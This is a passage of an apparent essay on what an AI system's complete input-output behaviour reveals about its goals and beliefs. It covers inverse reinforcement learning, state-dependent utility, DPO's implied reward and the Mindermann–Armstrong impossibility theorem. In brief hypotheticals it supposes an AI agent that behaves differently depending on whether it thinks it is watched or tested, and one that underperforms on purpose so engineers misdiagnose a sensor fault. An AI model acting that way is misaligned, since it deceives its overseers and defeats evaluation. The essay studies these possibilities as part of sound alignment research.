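f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s').

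T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and the sum covers every possible next state. The policy doesn't restrict v. With 5 states and 3 actions, for example, there are 15 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 5 missing numbers are the values of v.

This ambiguity is about whether the agent likes what it is doing or does it for the sake of something later. Suppose λ is 1 and a student studies on 80% of evenings and rests on the others. Studying then has a total advantage over resting of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If studying and resting lead to equally good futures, the whole advantage comes from liking studying more than resting. But if γ is 0.9 and studying leads to a future worth 2 more, because she will pass an exam, the future contributes 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, to the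 advantage. In that case she likes resting more than studying by about 0.41, and studies only for the exam.

We could find out which is true by cancelling the exam. If both activities then led to the same future, a student who enjoyed studying would still do it on 80% of evenings, while one who had studied for the exam would do it on about 40%. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two agents have the same reward function but sufficiently different environments or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant that is the same for every state and action.

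Some bonuses, such as those used in shaping, can be added to the reward without changing the agent's behaviour in the first environment. If the same bonuses also leave its behaviour in the second environment unchanged, we can't tell from the two policies whether the reward includes them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that "large enough" means a constant is the only bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment result to continuous states and actions, where the policy still doesn't determine shaping or the rewards for events with zero probability.

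The assumption of soft optimality also makes it possible to identify the indifferent chess player, who would choose every legal move equally often. But it requires treating a language model's probabilities as measures of preference, so the formula would convert them into rewards even if they were only predictions of text.

### Which ambiguities matter

Ambiguity about the reward function makes no practical difference if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines when this holds for different kinds of data and different uses. It holds, for example, when someone infers a reward function from an optimal agent in order to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because all reward functions that fit the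 full set of optimal choices have the same optimal policies.

The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose an agent can press a button that turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either colour gives the same average as a reward of 2 for red and 0 for green, so the agent would behave the same way under both. If an engineer then rewires the button so that it always turns on the green light, pressing it earns 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

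Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is very general. Whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change in the new environment, some reward function gives them exactly those values there and still fits all the original behaviour. They note that this depends on allowing the reward to vary with an action's outcome, as it does for the coloured lights.

Skalse and colleagues also found that an agent's errors can be informative. When a person compares two sequences of events and always picks the better one, her answers reveal only how the sequences rank. If she makes more errors when their values are closer, her error rate also reveals how far apart those values are. They warn that this works only with infinite data and the right model of the errors, and that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly.

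Someone with a complete table already knows how the network responds to every input, so she needs a reward function mainly for cases the table doesn't cover, such as a network with a new sensor or a more capable successor. The choice between reward functions matters most in these cases.

### One table for every environment

A complete table covers much more than behaviour in one environment. Suppose a network steers a robot through mazes, receiving a camera image and returning a move. Anyone with the table could simulate the robot in any maze that provides such images. They would look up the response to the first image, calculate where the move takes the robot, and then look up the response to the first two images together. They could do this for every environment with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, so they could run all of Amin and Singh's experiments without building any mazes.

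However, Amin and Singh assume that in each experiment the agent behaves optimally for that environment. An agent that doesn't yet know which maze it is in can't always do this. Suppose two mazes look identical from the entrance, but the food is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table has only one row for that first image, so the network has to respond to it the same way in both mazes. If it goes left, it might want the food and expect to be in the first maze, or want to avoid the food and expect to be in the second.

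Later images may show the agent which maze it is in, and longer rows of the table record what it does then. If the agent has become certain, those choices show what it prefers within that maze. But its earlier choices depend on both how likely it thought each maze was and how much it cared about the outcomes in each, and the table doesn't list these separately.

### Probabilities and payoffs

Two imaginary emergency dispatchers show how beliefs and desires can trade off. Each decides whether to send an ambulance when an alarm goes off. Not sending one has a payoff of 0, whether or not the alarm is genuine.

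| Dispatcher | Chance that the alarm is genuine | Payoff for sending if genuine | Payoff for sending if false | Expected payoff for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds | 0.5 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Sceptical | 0.1 | 50 | −0.56 | 4.5 |

The even-odds dispatcher gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The sceptical dispatcher also gets 4.5, from 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5/9 (0.56 is 5/9 rounded). The sceptic thinks genuine alarms are much rarer but cares much more about them relative to wasted trips.

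This works for any set of options. If p and u are one agent's probabilities and payoffs, another agent with different probabilities p' will rank all the options in the same way if its payoffs satisfy

p'(s) × u'(s, a) = p(s) × u(s, a)

for every state s and action a. We can choose any p' that gives each state some chance, and then solve for u'. Here, all of the sceptic's payoffs are 5 times the even-odds dispatcher's if the alarm is genuine, and 5/9 of them if it is false. If the dispatchers could also send a motorcycle, or two ambulances, we would multiply those payoffs by the same numbers and their choices would still match.

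The dispatchers still make the same choice when they learn more about an alarm. Suppose a caller gives details that are eight times as likely if the alarm is false. The even-odds dispatcher now puts the chance of a genuine alarm at 1 in 9, and the sceptic puts it at about 1 in 73. Both still send the ambulance, with expected payoffs of 0.22 and 0.14. If the details were twelve times as likely under a false alarm, both would refuse.

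This is because each dispatcher multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state. If they agree about how likely the evidence is in each state, both sides of the equation change by the same factor. Each dispatcher then divides by a total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The two totals differ, but each dispatcher divides all the options by the same total, so their order stays the same. Each sends an ambulance unless the evidence favours a false alarm by more than ten to one. They therefore respond identically to any evidence if they agree on how likely it is in each state.

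This assumes that they always choose the best option. If they were softly optimal with λ equal to 1, then given the caller's details, the even-odds dispatcher would send the ambulance 56% of the time and the sceptic 53%. A complete table would show this difference, but we could infer their beliefs from it only if we knew exactly how their expected payoffs determine the probabilities of their choices. Otherwise, a different λ could equally explain a gap of a few percentage points.

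The difference between the dispatchers would matter if their beliefs changed but their payoffs did not, perhaps through further training. If both came to believe that 5% of alarms were genuine, the sceptic would still send ambulances, but the even-odds dispatcher would stop, because it needs the chance of a genuine alarm to be above 9.1%. The same uncertainty applies to an AI agent that avoids a forbidden action. It may think that someone is probably watching and moderately dislike being caught, or think that this is unlikely but intensely dislike being caught. Learning that nobody had been watching closely would make more difference to an agent of the first kind.

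### Replies from decision theory

Economists and philosophers have studied this problem, known as state-dependent utility, for decades. The usual solution, which goes back to Leonard Savage, is to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Bets can then reveal beliefs. If a dispatcher has no preference between getting one point if the alarm is genuine and getting one point if it is false, it must think the alarm is equally likely to be either.

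The sceptical dispatcher would also have no preference between these bets, because it values a point nine times as much when the alarm is genuine. If we asked it how likely the alarm was to be genuine, and awarded points for accuracy under a rule that normally encourages honesty, it would say 50%, although it believes 10%. Savage excludes this dispatcher by assuming that a point is worth the same in both states.

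Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same to an agent whatever state the world is in. This is plausible when the prizes are points, but not always. In a letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man who would rather bet on his sick wife's survival than on a coin toss. The man may think she will probably live, or he may just have no use for the money if she dies. Similarly, an AI system that suspects it is in a simulation might care less about what happens there. So Savage's assumption is least secure when we want to know whether a system believes it is being tested.

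Even when the assumption holds, somebody has to decide which outcomes to treat as having the same value whatever happens. *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates this with two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. Suppose £1 will buy either 100 or 200 yen, and someone's choices fit the theory that she values a pound the same at either rate and thinks the two rates are equally likely. Her choices fit equally well with the theory that she values a yen the same at either rate and thinks the 100-yen rate has a probability of 2/3. Both theories satisfy Savage's assumption.

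Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, determine probabilities and utilities together without assuming that the agent has the same preferences in every state. One way to do this is to use hypothetical choices that stipulate how likely each state is. A language model's table has rows for such choices, including one in which the network is told that exactly 5% of alarms are genuine and asked what to do. An even-odds dispatcher that accepted this figure would not send an ambulance, while a sceptic that accepted it would.

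The table would then distinguish the two, but only if they accept the stipulated 5%. A network may instead treat the figure as a claim by a user who could be wrong or lying, and combine it with what it already believes. If it did so in every such row, its choices would again fit more than one combination of beliefs and payoffs. Asking it whether it accepted the figure would produce another output, which it might choose for reasons other than honesty.

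The problem also comes partly from assuming that the agent calculates a single expected value for each option. If it instead considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range, then under some conditions we can infer both its beliefs and its state-dependent payoffs from its choices. This is a reason to find out how a network makes decisions, but we could not learn from the table alone that it uses such a rule.

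### Beliefs about new environments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that an observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and ask how much its behaviour reveals about its beliefs. They treat those beliefs as a causal model of the world, which specifies what the agent expects each action to cause. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has seen it act.

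In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models make the same predictions about ordinary patients but disagree about these:

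| Recovery rate with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| According to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| According to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about the 40% of ordinary patients who naturally have the blood pressure that the drug produces. They disagree about what would happen to the other 60% if the drug moved them to that level. An observer who knows only how the system treated ordinary patients can't tell which model it uses, so can't tell which treatment it would choose.

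Bellot and colleagues calculated how wide this uncertainty is. For an agent that correctly understands ordinary patients, the expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other cases, the range might exclude zero, and the observer could rule out one of the treatments. This is more likely when the new drug produces a blood pressure that was already common. But if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

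A complete table answers the question about behaviour directly, because it has a row in which the input describes the second drug. If the system chooses treatment 1 in that row, and we know that it is trying to maximise the number of recoveries, we can conclude that it doesn't use the second model. We can't conclude this without knowing its aim, because a system that used the second model would also choose treatment 1 if it cared more than three times as much about each of the 20% of patients whom only treatment 1 would cure as about each of the 60% whom only treatment 0 would cure.

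Bellot and colleagues consider a milder version of this difficulty, in which the system maximises its own measure of health instead of the doctors'. They suppose that when the doctors' measure indicates health, the system's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The expected advantage of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the observer learns nothing. Their method therefore allows for some uncertainty about an agent's goal, but only if there is a limit on how far that goal could be from the assumed one.

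Even when an AI system's goal is known, some of its beliefs may have no effect on any of its choices. Bellot and colleagues conclude that behaviour reveals only approximately how much harm a system thinks its decisions cause, where harming someone means leaving them worse off than another decision would have. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half, so choosing between them harms nobody, or opposite halves, so either choice harms the patients the other would have cured. If no test could show in advance who belongs to which half, a system that cared only about the number of recoveries would act the same way whichever it believed.

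### The reward implied by a language model

For language models, there is a simple formula that turns output probabilities into rewards. It comes from the way developers train models on human ratings. They usually want a model that gives highly rated answers without straying too far from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

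Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where the sum covers every possible answer y, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the solution to this problem. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no benefit. This means that r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) has to be the same for every answer to the prompt. If we call this common value β log Z(x), we can rearrange to get

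r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

So the reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the model is to give it than the reference model is. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), developers can use this relation to train a model on people's preferences between answers without building a separate reward model.

Suppose that a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that β is 1. The implied reward depends on the reference model:

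| Reference probabilities | Log ratio for the first answer | Log ratio for the second answer | Advantage of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's table stays the same, with the first answer given four times as often as the second, but the preference the model seems to have depends on the reference model. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, the model seems to prefer the first. If the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model seems to prefer the second. If the reference is identical to the model, the model seems to have no preference. An even reference gives the same result as Cao and colleagues' formula for an agent that ignores the future, and makes the implied reward little more than a reward for following the policy.

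This reward is a candidate for what the model wants only if we assume that the model's outputs are the best compromise between getting the reward and staying close to that particular reference model. The reference then represents what the model would say if it had no preference between the answers. This assumption is reasonable in some cases. A model trained on letters may often end one with "Yours sincerely" only because people do. If later training makes that ending less common, the change may be better evidence of a preference than how likely the phrase still is.

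But the reference model is part of how developers produced the network, and it isn't in the network's table. Two companies could start from different reference models and end up with identical networks. The formula would attribute opposite preferences to them, much as history-based theories can attribute different goals to identical networks. The reference model might also have had preferences, and dividing by its probabilities would remove any that the later model still had. Training may also stop before reaching the best compromise, in which case the formula gives a reward that the model is not maximising.

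The formula also leaves out how much the model values one prompt compared with another. Rafailov and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, because both lead to the same answers. A model that disliked every question about chemistry could answer them exactly as a model that enjoyed them would. In a longer conversation, it might steer the user towards another subject, and the table would include that steering. But to infer from it that the model dislikes chemistry, we would need to know how the model expected the user to reply, so its beliefs would matter again.

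If the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the formula produces a reward for any network that does the same, including the chance network that came from a faulty disk. Being able to calculate a reward is therefore no evidence that the network wants anything. We would need some other reason to think that it was choosing its outputs for the sake of a reward.

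## Theorems: what the table fixes if the agent's rationality is unknown

The formulas for inferring a reward function from behaviour all assume something about how the agent turns its goals into actions. Without such an assumption, we can't tell whether an odd move in the corridor table is something the agent wanted or a mistake. Shah's plan is to avoid such an assumption by learning people's goals and shortcomings together. Introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah asks whether a machine could learn both from behaviour, and gives Armstrong's answer: "Not without more assumptions."

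### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong gave a proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Like Christiano, they considered an AI system that observes a person, and they assumed unlimited data. The system knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so watching for longer would teach it nothing.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if

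p(R) = π.

In their setting, each state leads to exactly one action, but a state can include the whole history so far. The proof works unchanged if the planner returns probabilities instead, so it also covers a language model's table.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner returns π when given R. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

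This planner ignores its reward function, which may seem like cheating, but more ordinary planners work too. Suppose a goal specifies the right move for each of the four coin positions in the corridor. For any such goal, we can describe a planner that works out the right move and then does the opposite in certain rows:

| Goal | Right moves for a coin in cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Rows in which the planner errs |
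|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | left, left, right, right | 1 |
| Go right | right, right, right, right | 2 |
| Go left | left, left, left, left | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Avoid the coin | right, right, left, left | 2, 4 and 5 |

All four pairs produce the same table. There are 16 possible lists of right moves, and each one fits the table if the planner errs in the rows where they differ. Choosing the account with the fewest mistakes doesn't decide between wanting the coin and wanting to go right, because each requires one mistake. The only list that requires no mistakes is "right, left, right, right", which repeats the table.

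Seeing the agent in more environments would not resolve the ambiguity, because the planner's pattern of mistakes can extend to any new environment. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore treat it as a third kind, in addition to the two that Amin and Singh described.

Behaviour does rule out some combinations. If we knew that the corridor agent errs only when the coin is in cell 1, we could conclude that its goal is to reach the coin. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, discusses an experiment by Evans and colleagues that shows how much it helps to know how an agent errs. Simulated agents walked around a town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops, and a program inferred which they liked. It considered only six planners, which differed in whether a nearby doughnut shop could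 tempt the agent, whether the agent foresaw this, and whether it knew which places were open. With so few possibilities, the program did well. But it sometimes concluded only that either the agent chooses very randomly or it doesn't foresee temptation, because an agent that chooses randomly looks much like one that hardly cares where it eats.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the theorem as one of the difficulties with learning from demonstrations, which is a reason to ask people for feedback instead. But giving feedback is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A rater who chooses the worse of two answers may have unusual tastes or may have misread one of them.

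### The cost of a wrong guess

An assistant that chose the wrong compatible reward function could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the best score it could have achieved under the person's true reward function minus the score it achieved. Suppose scores under R range from −10 to 10, and the assistant's policy scores 4. If R is the true reward function, its regret is 6. If the true one is −R, the policy scores −4 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 14.

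The two regrets add up to 20 whatever the policy scores, so at least one is 10 or more. Since R and −R both fit the person's behaviour, the assistant can't rule out either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to the reward function with the widest range of scores and conclude that every policy risks at least half the greatest possible regret. Everitt and colleagues had already proved the same bound for agents that receive corrupted rewards.

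### Three degenerate accounts

Mindermann and Armstrong describe three pairs that fit any policy but tell us nothing about it. For the corridor agent, they are:

1. A planner that returns the four moves in the table whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything.
2. A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each move in the table and 0 for any other.
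3. A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each move in the table and 0 for any other.

So the agent might want nothing, it might want only to do exactly what it does, or it might always do what it most dislikes. These pairs are called degenerate because none of them usefully separates the agent's aims from its shortcomings.

Rohin Shah has used the idea behind the second pair to show that any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximises some utility function. For every history h and action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent's policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step. (If some actions end the episode early, another policy might give up a point to last longer and earn more later. Setting the utility to 0 for every step after the first departure from the agent's policy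 prevents this.)

Shah was responding to an argument that any sufficiently intelligent AI system will pursue goals. The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The usual example of inconsistent preferences is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to get an apple back.

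But if her preferences are about whole histories, she may simply have enjoyed the exchanges. AI Impacts, a research group, compares such a person to an airline customer who isn't worried when the airline claims to have exploited her. Consistency rules out more behavior if utility can depend only on the state of the world at a particular time, but the theorem doesn't require this.

One objection is that developers usually train AI systems on outcomes, which would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. Shah accepts that facts about how people build AI systems can support the conclusion that these systems will have goals, but he claims that the mathematics of consistent preferences alone doesn't establish this. A complete table doesn't either, since we could write down such a utility function for any table.

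### The simplest account

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler theories to contrived ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be, and that the pair people would endorse is more complex.

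They prove the claim about the degenerate pairs by constructing them. They start with the shortest program that describes a compatible planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more instructions, such as "return this policy whatever the reward", turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra instructions take a hundred, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

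This holds in any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the code for one chosen pair is "0" and every other pair has a very long code. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

A similar construction shows that simplicity does little to separate a reward function from its negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

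−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If the corridor agent could want the coin and err in one row, it could also want to avoid the coin and err in the other three. The second account is longer by only two minus signs. Those few bits can still matter, because the usual simplicity-based prior halves an account's probability for each extra bit. But it isn't obvious which account should have the minus signs. An engineer can program a robot to maximise a score or to minimise a penalty, and the two programs may be equally long.

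The argument that the endorsed pair is more complex is less formal. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that it would have to specify every human bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner has to produce the right effect for each product, so knowing that the bias exists isn't enough.

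They also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A description of the endorsed pair would therefore include information about the people who endorse it as well as the person whose behaviour it explains. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and have not found one.

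Whether this is enough was disputed from the start. In the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which the machine learning conference NIPS published alongside the paper, one referee complained that the submitted version assumed the extra complexity without justifying it. The reply convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score but still wanted more emphasis on this part, considering it the main new contribution. The final version calls the claim about extra complexity a conjecture.

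### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same argument would show that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature. A physical theory divides the history of the universe, E, into initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E. In one degenerate version, C is empty and the only law is "E happens". In another, C is the whole of E and the laws do nothing. Both pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that gives E.

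The informal considerations also have parallels in physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that E does not, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Kokotajlo thought that few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is an inadequate guide to physical laws.

He then argued that none of these considerations shows that the intended planner and reward function are more complex than the alternatives. They may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour. They contain more information than the policy, but so does any particular way of generating the policy, since it could always have been generated in other ways. And if people's failure to find the intended pair were evidence that the pair is complex, physicists' failure to complete their theory would be evidence that the theory is complex.

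The intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. A program for a degenerate pair would then have to calculate the policy from the intended planner and reward function before adding its own instructions, making it slightly longer. Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, and it is consistent with everything Mindermann and Armstrong proved. If it is true, even a small difference in length could be decisive, because under the usual prior, 20 extra bits make a theory about a million times less likely.

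Armstrong replied that the three degenerate pairs were not the main problem, because two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs almost as degenerate would take their place, and anyone who added enough information to exclude those too would in effect have described the right pair by hand.

Armstrong also argued that the intended pair has to encode more information than the policy, because it implies how far each of a person's choices falls short of her goals. That shortfall is a complicated function with a different value in almost every state. The degenerate pairs imply that she never makes a mistake, or always makes the same one. He compared this to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two complex and largely unrelated pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into only the first.

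Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the pictures are unrelated. If a person's behaviour comes from the intended planner and reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour already contains what we need to calculate her mistakes. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the mistakes, but thought someone would have to find it, and that the fact that no one had was evidence against it. Their exchange leaves the conjecture unproved, but it doesn't give us a positive reason to believe Kokotajlo's hypothesis about human beings.

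They also disagreed about whether the comparison with physics is fair. Armstrong said that the decomposition "is not a natural fact about the world". He thought we treat people as having planners and rewards either to predict them more easily, as Dennett does, or to find out what would satisfy them. In his view, physicists try to predict events, including what would happen in other circumstances. This corresponds to finding the policy, and he saw dividing the policy into a planner and a reward as a further task.

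Kokotajlo thought that physicists also need their division between laws and conditions. If the only law is "E happens", then E would still have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, so we could conclude that posting them would have been harmless. But another participant pointed out that physicists can observe the same laws operating on many different conditions, whereas we observe a person's planner operating on only one reward function. A complete table of her behaviour has a row for every situation she could be in, but no row shows what she would do with different goals.

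The minus signs also matter more for goals than for physics. Kokotajlo objected that if simplicity couldn't distinguish R from −R, it couldn't distinguish any theory from a version of it with two reversals that cancel out. In physics this does little harm if the two versions predict the same events, but an assistant that acts on the wrong sign will do the opposite of what the person wants.

Kokotajlo suspected that the shortest account of a person's behaviour would have many parts, and that people would have to debate which of them were her goals. He thought simplicity could sometimes help identify them, but did not claim it would be enough. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little money, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We can explain this by adding several excuses to the theory that he cares, or by supposing that he wants people to think he cares.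 The second explanation is simpler, which is one reason to prefer it.

### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we can infer goals only by adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that we can't derive from behaviour. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) gives three examples: that a particular case of anchoring (such as the effect of the social security numbers) is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to think of options they have never seen.

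A small number of these might be enough. A program that had learned roughly what a preference is from a few labelled examples could then learn much more from novels, encyclopaedias and psychology papers. Without those examples, the texts would be more human behaviour to explain, and the program would have no reason to take them literally. Armstrong compares them to a dishonest politician's speeches. When someone says she would exercise if she were more rational, we learn about her goals only if we assume that she is honest and knows herself. The same applies to the rows of a network's table in which a user asks it what it wants.

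Armstrong also describes a more pessimistic possibility, in which preferences and biases are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate them. He thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and much less like racial bias or hindsight bias. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble each other, the program may sort the labelled examples correctly and then misclassify new ones. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

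### Looking inside

Armstrong has also considered whether knowing how the agent works would help. He distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge is knowing what the agent does in every situation, which a complete table provides. White-box knowledge is knowing its algorithm. Structured white-box knowledge is knowing both the algorithm and which parts of it are beliefs, preferences and so on.

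Many algorithms can produce the same table, and there are many ways to label the parts of one algorithm. Suppose an agent sends its observations to two modules, and both send signals to a third, which chooses the action. We might label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", but the diagram would look the same if we swapped the labels. We could also redraw the boundaries so that the third module includes almost the whole agent and the other two only pass signals along. This division is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler to describe because we don't have to say exactly where the original modules begin and end.

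One of Armstrong's examples is a machine whose full algorithm takes a few lines. It repeatedly presses either button 0 or button 1, starting with 0, and switches whenever someone presses a separate button, X. It might like pressing button 0, with X overriding its wishes half the time. It might like pressing button 1, with X allowing it to. Or it might always want to press whichever button X has selected, and never make a mistake. Knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us which description is right.

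Armstrong thinks that seeing an agent's algorithm isn't enough to identify its preferences without further assumptions about what counts as a preference. One such assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs when the agent receives new information. If we add enough assumptions of this kind, few ways of labelling the agent will satisfy them all.

Access to the algorithm also makes some assumptions much easier to apply. Armstrong imagines a program that searches an agent's source code for two components, one that assigns a number to each history and one that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the program can confirm that the agent always acts this way, it reports the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it reports a reward of zero. No program could recognise such components in every piece of code, but a short one could recognise them in many agents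 far more complex than itself.

If the corridor devices were written in this form, Armstrong's program would report that the coin-seeker wants the coin and the end-seeker wants the right-hand end. It would report zero for the list-reader, even though it has the same table. It would also report zero for a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate version that builds in assumptions about how people work.

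### From people to trained networks

The theorem and the degenerate pairs don't depend on anything specific to humans, so both apply to an AI system's table. But the evidence for the conjecture that the right pair is more complex comes from human psychology, and the conjecture is probably false for a traditional chess program. The program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, and writing it out takes much less space than listing its moves in every position. The shortest description of its behaviour may therefore contain a scoring rule and a search procedure that we would call its reward function and planner.

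Nobody writes separate parts like these for a large language model. The shortest description of its table might be its weights, or the training program plus the training data and the random numbers used. The training program may contain a reward function, but not necessarily the one the network learned to pursue.

A language model has one advantage over a person as a subject for this kind of inference. Its table includes rows in which the prompt gives it a goal, so we can see how the same network acts on many different goals, which gives us some evidence about its planner. Armstrong has argued that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't be the one that separates out preferences. One reader answered with the example of a hockey match. If we describe each team as trying to score in a particular goal, then when the teams change ends, we only have to switch the goals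 in our description. Armstrong replied that people find this division easy because they have a theory of mind, an ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, and that it might not be simple for a machine without one. He thought the question was worth investigating empirically.

Suppose that the corridor agent also accepts instructions:

| Instruction | Coin in 1 | Coin in 2 | Coin in 4 | Coin in 5 |
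|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the coin" | right | left | right | right |
| "Go to the right-hand end" | right | right | right | right |
| None | right | left | right | right |

When someone tells the agent to fetch the coin, it goes the wrong way if the coin is in cell 1. When someone tells it to go to the right-hand end, it makes no mistakes, so a coin in cell 2 doesn't distract it. Without instructions, it behaves exactly as it does when told to fetch the coin. The natural conclusion is that it wants the coin and has trouble finding it in cell 1.

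This conclusion depends on the normative assumptions that the agent adopts the goals people give it and that it has the same shortcomings when it pursues its own. Both are plausible for a simple device, but a more capable system might fail at a task on purpose. If the agent didn't want anyone to have the coin in cell 1, it could move right in that row and let the engineer conclude that its sensor was too weak.

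## Proposed rules for choosing one description as the goal

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that any goal fits any table if we are free to choose the planner, so settling on a single goal requires a further assumption. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed general rules for choosing one. Some select the description that best predicts the behaviour, while others select the shortest description or the one that makes the system most reasonable.

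### Dennett on prediction and patterns

Dennett proposed the best-known rule. What he calls the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He holds that the system really has those beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The predictions can be fairly loose. In chess, the strategy usually rules out only about 90% of an opponent's legal moves.

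The intentional stance also works on things that want nothing. If we treat a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is, our predictions will be perfect. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett responded by adding the condition that we must need the stance to predict the system well. Physics predicts the lectern just as well, so the lectern has no desires. But someone with a network's complete input-output table doesn't need the stance either, because they can look up every response.

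Dennett considered a similar problem about people in a passage of *True Believers* that *The intentional stance* quotes. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict the stock market days in advance from the movements of subatomic particles. Dennett argued that the Martians would be missing something that is really there, even though they never need to treat anyone as an agent with beliefs. A broker who wants to buy shares could place the order with many different words and finger movements, and the market would respond in the same way. The Martians could predict the effects of each version, but they wouldn't see what the versions had in common.

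Similarly, the refund network's table has a separate row for every way of wording an honest claim. A person could look up thousands of these rows, find "approve" in each, and never notice that all the claims included genuine receipts.

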